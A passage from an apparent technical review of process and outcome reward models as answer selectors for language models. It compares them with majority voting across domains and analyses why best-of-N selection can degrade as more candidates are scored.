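The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, so it grows in proportion to $T$. Neighbouring errors might partly cancel, and the theorem allows for this. It assumes that errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated and that the covariance of closer ones is never below $-\rho$. If the average variance per step is at least $\sigma^2$, then

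$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\;\ge\;(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

If each step's log score has an independent error of about 0.1, the total log score is typically off by 0.2 after 4 steps and by 0.5 after 25. An error of 0.5 multiplies or divides the score by 1.65. A generative PRM's written checks add randomness at each step, which raises the error bound. For an ORM, Lee and colleagues derive an error bound that does not depend on length.

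The contrast between the two kinds of verifier comes partly from the assumptions. The theorem for ORMs assumes that the variance of their error does not grow with solution length, which is most of what one would want to prove. The theorem for PRMs uses the product of the step scores, while the main experiments use the minimum, but the minimum has a similar weakness. If a PRM has an independent 2% chance of wrongly giving each correct step a low score, a flawless 5-step solution has a 0.90 probability of receiving no low scores, and a flawless 30-step solution has a 0.55 probability.

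The experiments only partly support the theory. Lee and colleagues trained and tested all four kinds of verifier on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 domains, and sorted the solutions into eight groups by length, from 1–2 steps to 14–162 steps. As solutions got longer, the PRMs' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell considerably more than the ORMs'. They also measured how each verifier's improvement over the majority vote correlated with the average solution length in each domain. The correlation was −0.608 for the generative PRM, close to zero (−0.058) for the ordinary PRM, and positive for both kinds of ORM.

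Long solutions are also more likely to contain a mistake that the generator later corrects. If a PRM's training data stops at the first wrong step of each solution, it contains no successful corrections. And when a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a correction cannot raise it. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.95 gets 0.1, even if the third step repaired the second. The PRM may be right about the bad step and still wrong about the final answer, which is what matters for selection.

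Lee and colleagues measured the effect on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the wrong steps. In 15.3% of cases, the solution contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these. Increasing the verifier's size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, possibly because the larger PRMs had learned the stop-at-the-first-mistake assumption more thoroughly.

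An ORM could do well on such solutions by remembering the answers to well-known problems. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and the drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter models. So these ORMs depended on the reasoning, though they may have depended less on the question, as Xu and colleagues found for other verifiers.

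Length can also affect a score directly, regardless of the quality of the steps. *CoLD* (2025) describes length bias as inherent in PRMs and corrects for it with a separate estimate of the bias. Choosing among 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates by the corrected scores gave better answers than choosing by ordinary PRM scores.

### Noisy, filtered and unbalanced training labels

Some of a verifier's weaknesses come from its training labels. To isolate the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. When tested on GSM8K, the ordinary PRM was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while the generative PRM was more robust.

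Outside mathematics, developers rarely have human labels. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labelled the steps for MMLU-Pro by looking for the first bad step in each solution. It was also told to mark a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. Such labels partly measure how easy a step is to check, and a PRM trained on them could penalise a correct but difficult step. But noise of this kind does not seem to explain much of the PRMs' weakness. When Lee and colleagues replaced about 60% of the labels with ones from a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the accuracy of best-of-16 with the ordinary PRM rose only from 65.55% to 66.57%. The new labels may have been noisy too.

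Filtering the training data for generative verifiers causes a further problem. The filter discards any check that contradicts the known labels. To pass, a check for an ORM needs one correct verdict, while a check for a PRM needs a correct verdict on every step up to the first mistake. If each step verdict is independently right 95% of the time, a PRM check of a correct 4-step solution survives with probability 0.81, and one of a correct 20-step solution with probability 0.36. The filter therefore unintentionally removes a larger share of long solutions than short ones.

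On MMLU-Pro, filtering kept 51.1% of the checks for the generative ORM and 28.0% for the generative PRM. In engineering, where solution lengths shifted most, it kept only 13.5% for the PRM. Lee and colleagues compared the solution lengths in the training and test data using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in length that would turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.202 before filtering, 0.532 after filtering for the ORM and 3.083 after filtering for the PRM. The generative PRM tended to improve least on the majority vote in the domains with the largest distances, with a correlation of −0.625.

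That correlation does not prove that the length shift caused the poor results, since domains with long solutions may be hard for other reasons. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the PRM's checks and cut the distance to 2.001, but best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 64.26% to 64.82%. If length were the main problem, removing a third of the shift should have helped more. In mathematics, the same filtering brought the training lengths closer to the test lengths, so the filtering is not always harmful.

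Labels can also be accurate but unbalanced. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A solution with one mistake, in its tenth step, contributes nine correct steps and one wrong one. They argue that cross-entropy training on such data produces PRMs that accept too many plausible wrong steps. On PRMBench, a benchmark of step-level errors, the widely used Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 78.8% of the wrong ones. This pattern is common but not universal. The generative GenPRM-7B accepted only 26% of the wrong steps, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones.

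Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM to score a correct continuation of a partial solution higher than a wrong one. Some of the wrong continuations are later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. With PRISM, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%.

A control experiment suggests that imbalance may not be the full explanation. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the same PRM further on the same matched pairs of correct and wrong steps, once with the usual loss and once with the pairwise loss. The usual loss lowered the acceptance of wrong steps only to 67.3%, while the pairwise loss lowered it to 61.8%. Balancing the data had therefore achieved little by itself. However, both runs started from a PRM already trained on unbalanced data, and a model trained on balanced data from the start might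 behave differently.

They also prove that accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones have different consequences. As the number of samples grows, Iyengar's formula for the accuracy of a randomly chosen accepted candidate approaches the share of accepted candidates that are correct. If the generator is right 40% of the time and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 20% of wrong ones, that limit is 77%. If the verifier accepts no wrong solutions, the limit is 100% however many correct ones it rejects. They infer that wrong rejections merely slow selection down, but this is true only if the verifier accepts no wrong solutions. If the verifier in the first example also rejects 40% of correct solutions, the limit falls from 77% to 67%, and more samples can't recover the lost accuracy.

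### A different generator

Even with familiar questions and accurate labels, a verifier can fail because the solutions come from another model. One cause, which doesn't depend on training data, is that a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* prompted general language models to act as verifiers without special training, so none had learned to score a particular generator's solutions. Each of 15 models checked solutions from all 15. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake.

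The likely reason is that strong generators make mistakes that are less obvious. A weak generator contradicts itself or miscalculates, while a strong one may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. A separate language model checked the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from more capable generators. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a verifier that relies on consistency will miss errors that are consistent.

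Such a change can make an acceptance much less informative. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from either generator. The log-likelihood ratio of an acceptance is then $\log(0.95/0.32)=1.09$ with the weaker generator and $\log(0.95/0.83)=0.14$ with the stronger one. A rejection is still informative with the stronger generator, at −1.22, but the verifier now rejects few candidates, so switching to a better generator can make the same verifier nearly irrelevant.

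The verifiers in the same experiments made a different kind of error on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where they wrongly rejected a correct one.

Trained PRMs have an additional difficulty when their labels come from sampled continuations, because those labels record how often one particular generator succeeds. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this from the PRM's ordinary errors. Let $r$ be the PRM's score for a partial solution, $q_1$ the probability that the generator behind the training labels would finish it correctly, and $q_2$ the same probability for the generator in use. Then

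$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2)$$

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second is the difference between the generators. If the first generator succeeds 80% of the time from some point and the second succeeds 30% of the time, a PRM that learned its task perfectly would still be off by 0.5.

They measured the two parts of the error on mathematics problems with images. When they kept the same generator used for labelling, the errors were centred on zero for familiar problems and much larger on a geometry dataset held out of training. They then had a weaker model finish each partial solution 16 times. The PRM's scores were too high even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones, where both parts of the error could contribute.

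Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had already found the same optimism in text-only mathematics. Two well-known PRMs overestimated the chance of success, most of all for weaker generators and for problems from AIME, a difficult American competition. A PRM receives the question and the steps but not the identity of the generator, so it gives a partial solution the same score whether a strong or a weak model will continue it, and that score cannot be right for both.

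This optimism does not always affect the choice of an answer. Park and colleagues note that best-of-N needs only the order of the scores, so scores that are too high do no harm if the order stays the same. Also, the answer in a complete solution is right or wrong no matter which generator might have continued it, so $q_1=q_2$. The mismatch matters for search methods that choose among partial solutions, and it can also affect the score of a complete solution when that score is a minimum or product that includes earlier steps.

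Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the combined effect by using their PRMs, built on a Qwen model, to select among solutions from a Qwen and a Llama generator. On 100 problems from MATH-500, PRISM improved on the original PRM with both generators, but clearly more with Llama, the unfamiliar generator. They took this to suggest that over-generous scores do the most harm on unfamiliar solutions. This evidence is indirect because the two generators also differ in ability, and a weaker generator produces more wrong solutions for a stricter verifier to reject.

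## Verifiers and majority votes compared inside and outside the training domain

Errors in a verifier's scores matter only if they change the answer the system returns. A verifier can do much worse on unfamiliar questions and still choose better answers than a majority vote, because the generator often does worse on them too. The fairest test has the verifier and the vote choose from the same candidates.

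Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, compared a plain vote with votes weighted by five mathematics PRMs and by VersaPRM, a PRM they trained on all 14 domains of MMLU-Pro. They used about 2,060 questions from those domains. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, also weighted votes, using a mathematics PRM on science, commonsense and logic questions. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used four mathematics verifiers for best-of-N only, with candidates from Qwen3-235B, a much larger generator. Lee and colleagues also used best-of-N, but they trained and tested their verifiers on the same 14 domains.

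| Source and rule | Questions | Verifier's training | Plain vote, % | With verifier, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, weighted vote, 16 samples | Mathematics (150) | Mathematics, five PRMs | 62.4 | 64.1 to 67.2 |
| | Mathematics (150) | 14 domains | 62.4 | 68.9 |
| | 13 other domains (about 1,900) | Mathematics, five PRMs | 56.6 | 56.8 to 57.7 |
| | 13 other domains (about 1,900) | 14 domains | 56.6 | 60.3 |
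| | Law alone (145) | Mathematics, five PRMs | 35.9 | 35.7 to 37.2 |
| | Law alone (145) | 14 domains | 35.9 | 43.9 |
| Fadeeva and colleagues, weighted vote, 5 samples | MATH (500) | Mathematics | 75.2 ± 0.6 | 78.0 ± 0.2 |
| | Science (500) | Mathematics | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 61.5 ± 0.6 |
| | Commonsense (500) | Mathematics | 40.9 ± 1.2 | 43.2 ± 0.5 |
| | Logic puzzles (100) | Mathematics | 54.6 ± 1.4 | 51.4 ± 1.6 |
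| Liu, best-of-12 | MATH-500 (500) | Mathematics, four verifiers | 95.2 (93–97) | 92.8 to 95.6 |
| | AIME 2024 (30) | Mathematics, four verifiers | 36.7 (20–53) | 33.3 to 56.7 |
| | AIME 2025 (30) | Mathematics, four verifiers | 33.3 (17–50) | 33.3 to 36.7 |
| | GPQA, graduate-level science (198) | Mathematics, four verifiers | 33.3 (27–40) | 26.8 to 32.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, best-of-16, 8B generator | 14 domains (2,063) | 14 domains, four verifiers | 57.5 | 64.3 to 70.0 |
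| The same, 70B generator | 14 domains (2,063) | 14 domains, four verifiers | 72.0 | 72.2 to 76.0 |

The figures after ± show how much the results varied over five repetitions on the same questions. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals for the vote's accuracy, which allow for the choice of questions. Neither gives the uncertainty of the difference between two rules. Suppose that out of $n$ questions a verifier rescues $b$ that the vote got wrong and loses $c$ that the vote got right. Then

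$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

A net loss of six questions out of 198 is a difference of 3.0 points. The standard error is 1.6 points if the verifier lost eight questions and rescued two, but 3.2 points if it lost 23 and rescued 17, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance. Two accuracies give only the net loss, $b-c$, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

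### Weighted votes

All five mathematics PRMs improved on the plain majority vote in mathematics, by 1.7 to 4.8 points, but they added only 0.2 to 1.1 points across the other 13 domains combined. The gain shrank gradually with distance from mathematics, from 2.3 to 3.3 points in physics, to 0.5 to 2.0 in chemistry, and to between −0.3 and 0.5 in philosophy. The abstract of *VersaPRM* reports a 1.3-point gain in law for the Qwen PRM, but in the full results that gain is for another PRM, Math-Shepherd, and the Qwen PRM gained 0.35 points, or half a question out of 145.

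The PRMs did hardly any harm in these domains either. The largest loss in any domain was 1.0 point in engineering, which is one or two questions. When a verifier gives all answers similar average scores, the most common answer still wins, so a weighted vote can lose the verifier's benefit without doing much worse than a plain vote.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that their mathematics PRM also helped outside mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the generator and five samples, it added 2.5 points on science questions and 2.3 on commonsense questions, nearly as much as the 2.8 it added on MATH. With 25 samples, it added 3.6 points on science, 3.2 on commonsense and 4.0 on MATH. These gains are well above the variation between repetitions.

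The two studies used different verifiers, which may explain part of the disagreement. *VersaPRM* used a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K, while Fadeeva and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Kuang and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two PRMs on MATH, and best-of-N was nine points more accurate with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A better mathematics verifier may also keep more of its ability outside mathematics.

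On logic puzzles, however, weighting the vote with the better PRM lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 51.4% with five samples. The test had only 100 puzzles, so the loss amounts to about three of them, and it is only about one and a half times the combined variation between repetitions. With 25 samples, the loss disappeared, as the plain vote scored 56.0% and the weighted vote 56.2%. The two votes may also have used different samples, because their average token counts differ slightly, although they shared the same samples according to the method description.

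Results with other generators and a second verifier show that whether weighting helps depends on more than the domain. The second verifier, ReProbe, is a small network of about 20 million parameters that takes the generator's internal activity as input and was also trained on mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the change in percentage points from a plain to a weighted vote, first with 5 samples and then with 25.

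| Generator and verifier | Science | Commonsense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics PRM | +2.5, +3.6 | +2.3, +3.2 | −3.2, +0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics PRM | −1.0, −2.0 | +1.3, +0.4 | −1.8, −2.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics PRM | +4.2, +6.5 | +2.4, +1.9 | +1.6, +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe | −0.2, −1.6 | −1.8, −4.2 | −1.8, +0.2 |

On the same science questions, the same PRM gained 6.5 points with Gemma's solutions and lost 2.0 with Llama's. The clearest loss was on commonsense questions, where ReProbe with 25 samples lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 43.6%. Each figure varied by only 0.4 points between repetitions. So a weighted vote can noticeably lower accuracy outside the training domain, even though the five PRMs in *VersaPRM* caused almost no loss.

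The way a PRM's step scores are combined can matter as much as the domain. Fadeeva and colleagues multiplied the step scores in their main experiments. When they used the minimum instead, with the Qwen generator and 25 samples, accuracy on the logic puzzles rose from 56.2% to 65.3%, nine points above the plain vote. A product penalises long solutions, and those for the logic puzzles averaged 10.5 steps. But the commonsense solutions averaged 9.9 steps, and the minimum and the product gave nearly the same accuracy on them. With only 100 puzzles, the nine-point gain is weak evidence that multiplying the scores lowered accuracy.

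On one science question, a weighted vote overturned a correct majority. The question was whether the word "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. Two of three sampled solutions answered yes and received scores of 0.001 and 0.074. The third answered no and received 0.416, so the weighted vote returned the wrong answer.

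The verifier's low scores were partly deserved, although Fadeeva and colleagues present this as a case of a verifier badly suited to the task. Neither of the two correct solutions used alphabetical order. The reasoning in one was that "pink" would not be on the page, which contradicts its answer of "yes", and the reasoning in the other was that "pink" is a word commonly found in dictionaries. The wrong solution at least didn't contradict itself. When a question has only two options, bad reasoning often leads to the right one, and a verifier that judges the reasoning will then count against the right answer.

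### Best-of-N

Best-of-N loses more than a weighted vote when the verifier's scores become uninformative, because it then returns a random candidate's answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single sample was right 50.3% of the time and a majority vote over 16 samples was right 57.5% of the time. With uninformative scores, best-of-16 would therefore score about seven points below the majority vote. A weighted vote would lose nothing if the same verifier gave every candidate about the same score.

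Zeng and colleagues found this difference between the rules when using the same PRMs and candidates. Under best-of-N, the mathematics PRMs did not beat the plain vote outside mathematics, even in the group of related subjects (physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science), where weighted voting with each of the five PRMs had improved on the vote by 0.6 to 1.6 points.

Liu's results concern best-of-N alone, so they say little about whether the same verifiers would have helped as voting weights. The generator wrote 12 solutions per question. Converting the accuracies into numbers of questions makes the size of the differences easier to judge:

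| Rule | MATH-500 (500) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, questions right | 476 | 11 | 10 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −12 | −1 | 0 | −8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | −3 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| AceMath-72B, an ORM | +2 | +6 | +1 | −6 |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a generative verifier | −8 | −1 | +1 | −13 |
| At least one candidate right | 493 | 17 | 13 | 105 |

On GPQA, all four verifiers answered fewer questions correctly than the majority vote, by 2 to 13 questions. ThinkPRM's loss of 13 is more than two standard errors if the verifier changed the outcome of at most 42 questions. AceMath's loss of six would reach two standard errors only if AceMath changed the outcome of at most nine. The four losses are not independent evidence, since all the verifiers chose from the same candidates for the same 198 questions. Together, the losses make it likely that these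 verifiers did not help on GPQA, but not that each of them did harm.

Training on mathematics may not be the main reason for these losses. Liu also had an ordinary language model without verifier training rate its own solutions from 0 to 10, then selected the highest-rated one. This method scored 26.3% on GPQA, about the same as ThinkPRM, so the solutions may have been hard to check. Grading also introduced errors. The paper describes GPQA as a test with lettered options, but several of its examples have free-form answers, and the grader rejected at least two correct answers because of their wording.

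Three of the four verifiers also scored lower than the vote on MATH-500, which is well inside their training domain. All four had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.86 there, so they could tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But the vote was already right on 476 of the 500 questions, and only 17 of the rest had a correct candidate for a verifier to pick, so a few wrong choices on questions where the vote was right were enough to bring a verifier's score below the vote's. Lee and colleagues report a similar result on GSM8K and MATH, where best-of-N with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter ORM trained on mathematics did worse than the vote.

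AIME 2024 left more room for improvement, since the vote was right on 11 of the 30 problems and six more had a correct answer among the candidates. AceMath chose a correct answer on all 17, so it rescued six problems that the vote got wrong and lost none that the vote got right. If rescues and losses were equally likely, six of one and none of the other would occur about 3% of the time. The 72B PRM solved four more problems than the vote, while the smaller PRM and ThinkPRM each solved one fewer than the vote. On AIME 2025, no verifier beat the vote by more than one problem. AceMath's lead is therefore good evidence that it helped on AIME 2024, but weak evidence of how much it would help on other problem sets.

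### What training on many domains repairs

VersaPRM improved the weighted vote in all 14 domains, with gains ranging from 1.5 points in history to 7.9 in law. The gain in law is 11 or 12 questions out of 145, too few to estimate its size precisely. Best-of-N with VersaPRM was also more accurate than the vote in mathematics, the related subjects and the remaining domains, so training on many domains corrected the failure that the mathematics PRMs had shown with best-of-N.

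VersaPRM was trained on about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, so its gains might have come only from exposure to the benchmark's format. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on the mathematics part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size from all domains. Both training sets had the same format, but the PRM trained on the random sample did better outside mathematics, and slightly better in mathematics too. The variety of the data therefore mattered as well as the format.

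Lee and colleagues used the same training questions and solutions for four kinds of verifier and tested them on five generators. With 16 candidates per question, every kind beat the vote with every generator. The generative ORM did best and improved on the vote in all 14 domains. The averages over all domains, each the mean of five runs, were:

| Generator | Plain vote, % | Ordinary ORM, % | Ordinary PRM, % | Generative ORM, % | Generative PRM, % | Coverage, % |
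|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

These results show that best-of-N does not always lose to a majority vote outside mathematics. The verifiers were trained only on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, yet the largest gains came with SmolLM3-3B. A verifier trained on the relevant subject can therefore remain useful when the generator changes.

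However, the verifiers had also seen training questions from every domain in the test. The results therefore show that a verifier can learn to judge law or history, but not that it could judge a subject missing from its training. VersaPRM gained least in history, which had only 81 training questions according to Lee and colleagues, against about 500 in most domains. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the small gains, since VersaPRM gained only 2.1 points in health, which had 456 questions, and 2.3 in economics, which had 500.

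Training on questions from other domains can help a verifier even in a domain its training data already covers. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier on each domain and tested it on that domain, best-of-16 accuracy for the ordinary ORM and PRM was much lower than when they trained on all 14 domains. The generative verifiers lost little accuracy and improved in some domains. They may need less data because they can draw on what the underlying model already knows.

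That knowledge limits how much extra training data can help. Zeng and colleagues further trained two similar PRMs on data from all domains, one built on a mathematics-specialised Qwen model and the other on a general Llama model. The Qwen-based PRM produced the worse verifier, which they attribute to the Qwen model's limited knowledge outside mathematics.

Obtaining labels is another obstacle to extending a verifier to new subjects. The language model that labelled the steps for VersaPRM had the correct answer to each question. Zeng and colleagues estimate from a small manual check that it labelled about 75% of solutions correctly. When they withheld both the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, its agreement with the manual check fell from 83% to 7% on solutions it had first labelled as fully correct. A developer who wants a verifier for a new subject therefore still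 needs questions with known answers.

Lee and colleagues also tested their verifiers beyond MMLU-Pro, applying them without further training to GPQA and to medical and legal examinations. The generative ORM beat the other three verifiers on GPQA, and both generative verifiers beat the ordinary ones on the examinations. For the examinations, the researchers kept only two of the five generators because the others did worse than random guessing. These tests mainly compare verifiers with each other, so they support choosing a generative ORM more than they show whether it beats a majority vote in a new subject.

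The methods were compared on the same candidates but used different amounts of computation. The generative ORM, which averaged ten written checks per solution, took 0.057 seconds of normalised computing time per solution, over 100 times as long as the ordinary verifiers.

### Stronger generators

The verifiers' advantage over the majority vote was smallest with Llama-3.1-70B, the strongest generator that Lee and colleagues tested. The ordinary ORM and PRM beat the vote by only 0.1 and 0.6 points, and the generative ORM by 4.0. A lack of correct candidates does not fully explain the smaller gain, because coverage exceeded the vote's accuracy by 18.2 points with both this generator and Gemma-2-9B. The generative ORM closed 53% of that gap for Gemma but only 22% for the 70B model. The stronger model's mistakes may be harder to detect, which would explain the difference, but the two generators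 also differ in other ways.

Zeng and colleagues tried VersaPRM on DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained for reasoning, using the law questions and 16 samples for each. Voting weighted by VersaPRM was slightly more accurate than plain majority voting or voting weighted by a Qwen mathematics PRM, though they call this result preliminary. Liu's comparison is newer and uses another large generator, but its verifiers are specialised in mathematics, so it cannot show whether a verifier trained on many subjects would have avoided the losses on GPQA. The smaller gains with Llama-3.1-70B suggest that trained verifiers may also add little for the leading closed models of 2026, but none of the four studies tests them on solutions from those models.

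## Why more samples and wider search can make a verifier's choice worse

A verifier that chooses well among 16 candidates can choose badly among 1,000, even with the same questions and generator. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly once their verifier ranked more than 400 candidates. Each extra candidate may be correct, but it may also be a wrong solution that the verifier scores above all the correct ones.

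### The winner's curse

A verifier's score is the solution's true quality plus an error. Among equally good candidates, best-of-N picks the one with the largest error in its favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and overpays.

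Suppose every candidate has a true quality of 0.5 and the verifier's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score then averages 0.50 with one candidate, 0.65 with ten, 0.75 with 100 and 0.82 with 1,000, although the chosen solution is no better than the rest.

Inflated scores alone do not lower accuracy, however. Suppose that a share $p$ of solutions are correct, and that the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ but with means that differ by $\Delta$. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a solution with score $s$ is correct are

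$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,(s-m)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $m$ is halfway between the two means. The odds increase with $s$, so the highest score is also the most trustworthy, and the accuracy of best-of-N rises towards 100% as $N$ grows. More samples can do harm only if the very highest scores are less trustworthy than slightly lower ones.

One rare kind of mistake is enough for that. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and a verifier scores almost every wrong solution below every correct one. The exception is a deceptive kind of wrong solution, which makes up 1% of samples and gets the highest score of all. Best-of-N is right when the candidates include a correct solution and no deceptive one, which has probability $0.99^N-0.59^N$:

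| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of best-of-N | 40% | 84% | 91% | 72% | 37% |

The verifier's AUROC on this question is 0.98, yet when it picks from 100 candidates, its choice is less likely to be correct than a single unchecked sample. A weighted vote would be safe, because 100 samples contain only about one deceptive solution and about 40 correct ones.

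### When the decline is certain

Khalaf and colleagues call this pattern *reward hacking*: the score of the chosen response keeps rising while its true quality falls. To analyse it, they rank everything the generator might write by its score and describe each response by its percentile $u$, from 0 to 1. Best-of-N returns a response at percentile $u$ with probability density $Nu^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $N$ grows. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the average quality of the chosen response is

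$$Q_N=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

They prove that $Q_N$ must eventually fall if $q$ is decreasing at the very top of the scale. For questions with a right answer, $q(u)$ is the share of solutions at percentile $u$ that are correct. Reward hacking in their sense also requires $q$ to be increasing at the bottom, so that optimisation helps at first. If $q$ is increasing at both ends, they conclude that more samples keep helping. Errors in the middle of the scale therefore cannot cause an eventual decline, however large they are.

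Their broader main theorem, that $Q_N$ has at most one turning point for any bounded $q$, is not true in general, though it holds when $q$ itself changes direction only once. Suppose the correct solutions are exactly those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of verifier score and those in the top 1%. Best-of-N is then right 41% of the time with one sample, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 95% with 300. Such cases matter for HedgeTune, their method for choosing $N$ from labelled examples, because it assumes a single peak.

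Khalaf and colleagues also tested whether the decline occurs in practice. They trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true quality, and then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, including some where they had corrupted a quarter of the training labels, the true quality of the chosen response rose and then fell as the number of responses to choose from grew. The prompts were general instructions, so these results concern preferred responses rather than correct answers.

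Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead ask how much harm a verifier with a given average error can do. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between the verifier's score and the true quality, over responses from the generator. They prove that for any large enough $N$, there are cases where best-of-N falls short of a good reference policy by at least about $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

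The square root comes from concentrating all the error in rare responses. If the verifier is wrong by $\delta$ on a fraction $1/N$ of responses and correct on the rest, its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2=\delta^2/N$, so $\delta=\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $N=400$, $\delta$ is 1, so the verifier gives a perfect score to a worthless response. One response in 400 is like this, and a batch of 400 contains at least one with probability 63%. This is the worst case, and a verifier with the same average error spread evenly would do much less damage.

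Huang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the harm. For a question with a right answer, the natural reference is the generator restricted to its correct solutions. If the generator is right with probability $p$, their theorem then limits the shortfall of best-of-N to the order of

$$e^{-pN}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

once $N$ is at least $1/p$. The exponential reflects the risk that no candidate is correct, and the square root reflects selection pressure. The best compromise is near $N=\frac{1}{p}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$. The deceptive-solution example has $p=0.4$ and $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, which gives six candidates, and accuracy there peaked at eight. The close match is partly luck, since the theorem leaves the constants open.

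On a hard question with $p=0.01$, the same formula gives 230 candidates. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ is then 1.5, more than the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Hard questions need more samples before a right answer is likely to appear, but the extra samples also make it more likely that the verifier will badly overrate at least one wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues used the OASST reward model to select GSM8K answers from several generators. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples $N$ grew, which the theory allows.

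### Easy questions and rare wrong answers

These theorems don't establish which wrong solutions score highest in practice. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined this using two generators and two verifiers. Their ORM was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose reward model, and their PRM was Skywork-o1-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B. The plain vote, best-of-N and the weighted vote each used 32 samples. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 questions each from GSM8K and MATH and 200 from OlympiadBench. In the last three rows, scores also determined which unfinished solutions the generator continued.

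| Method | Qwen2.5-3B: GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 78 | 46 | 24 | 85 | 38 | 11 |
| Plain vote | 83 | 64 | 31 | 91 | 57 | 16 |
| Best-of-N, ORM | 83 | 65 | 31 | 91 | 47 | 18 |
| Best-of-N, PRM | 87 | 61 | 34 | 95 | 62 | 23 |
| Weighted vote, ORM | 83 | 67 | 31 | 89 | 53 | 20 |
| Weighted vote, PRM | 86 | 60 | 36 | 94 | 62 | 24 |
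| Tree search, ORM | 92 | 67 | 34 | 90 | 43 | 13 |
| Tree search, PRM | 95 | 71 | 31 | 95 | 57 | 19 |
| Beam search | 95 | 73 | 34 | 94 | 56 | 15 |

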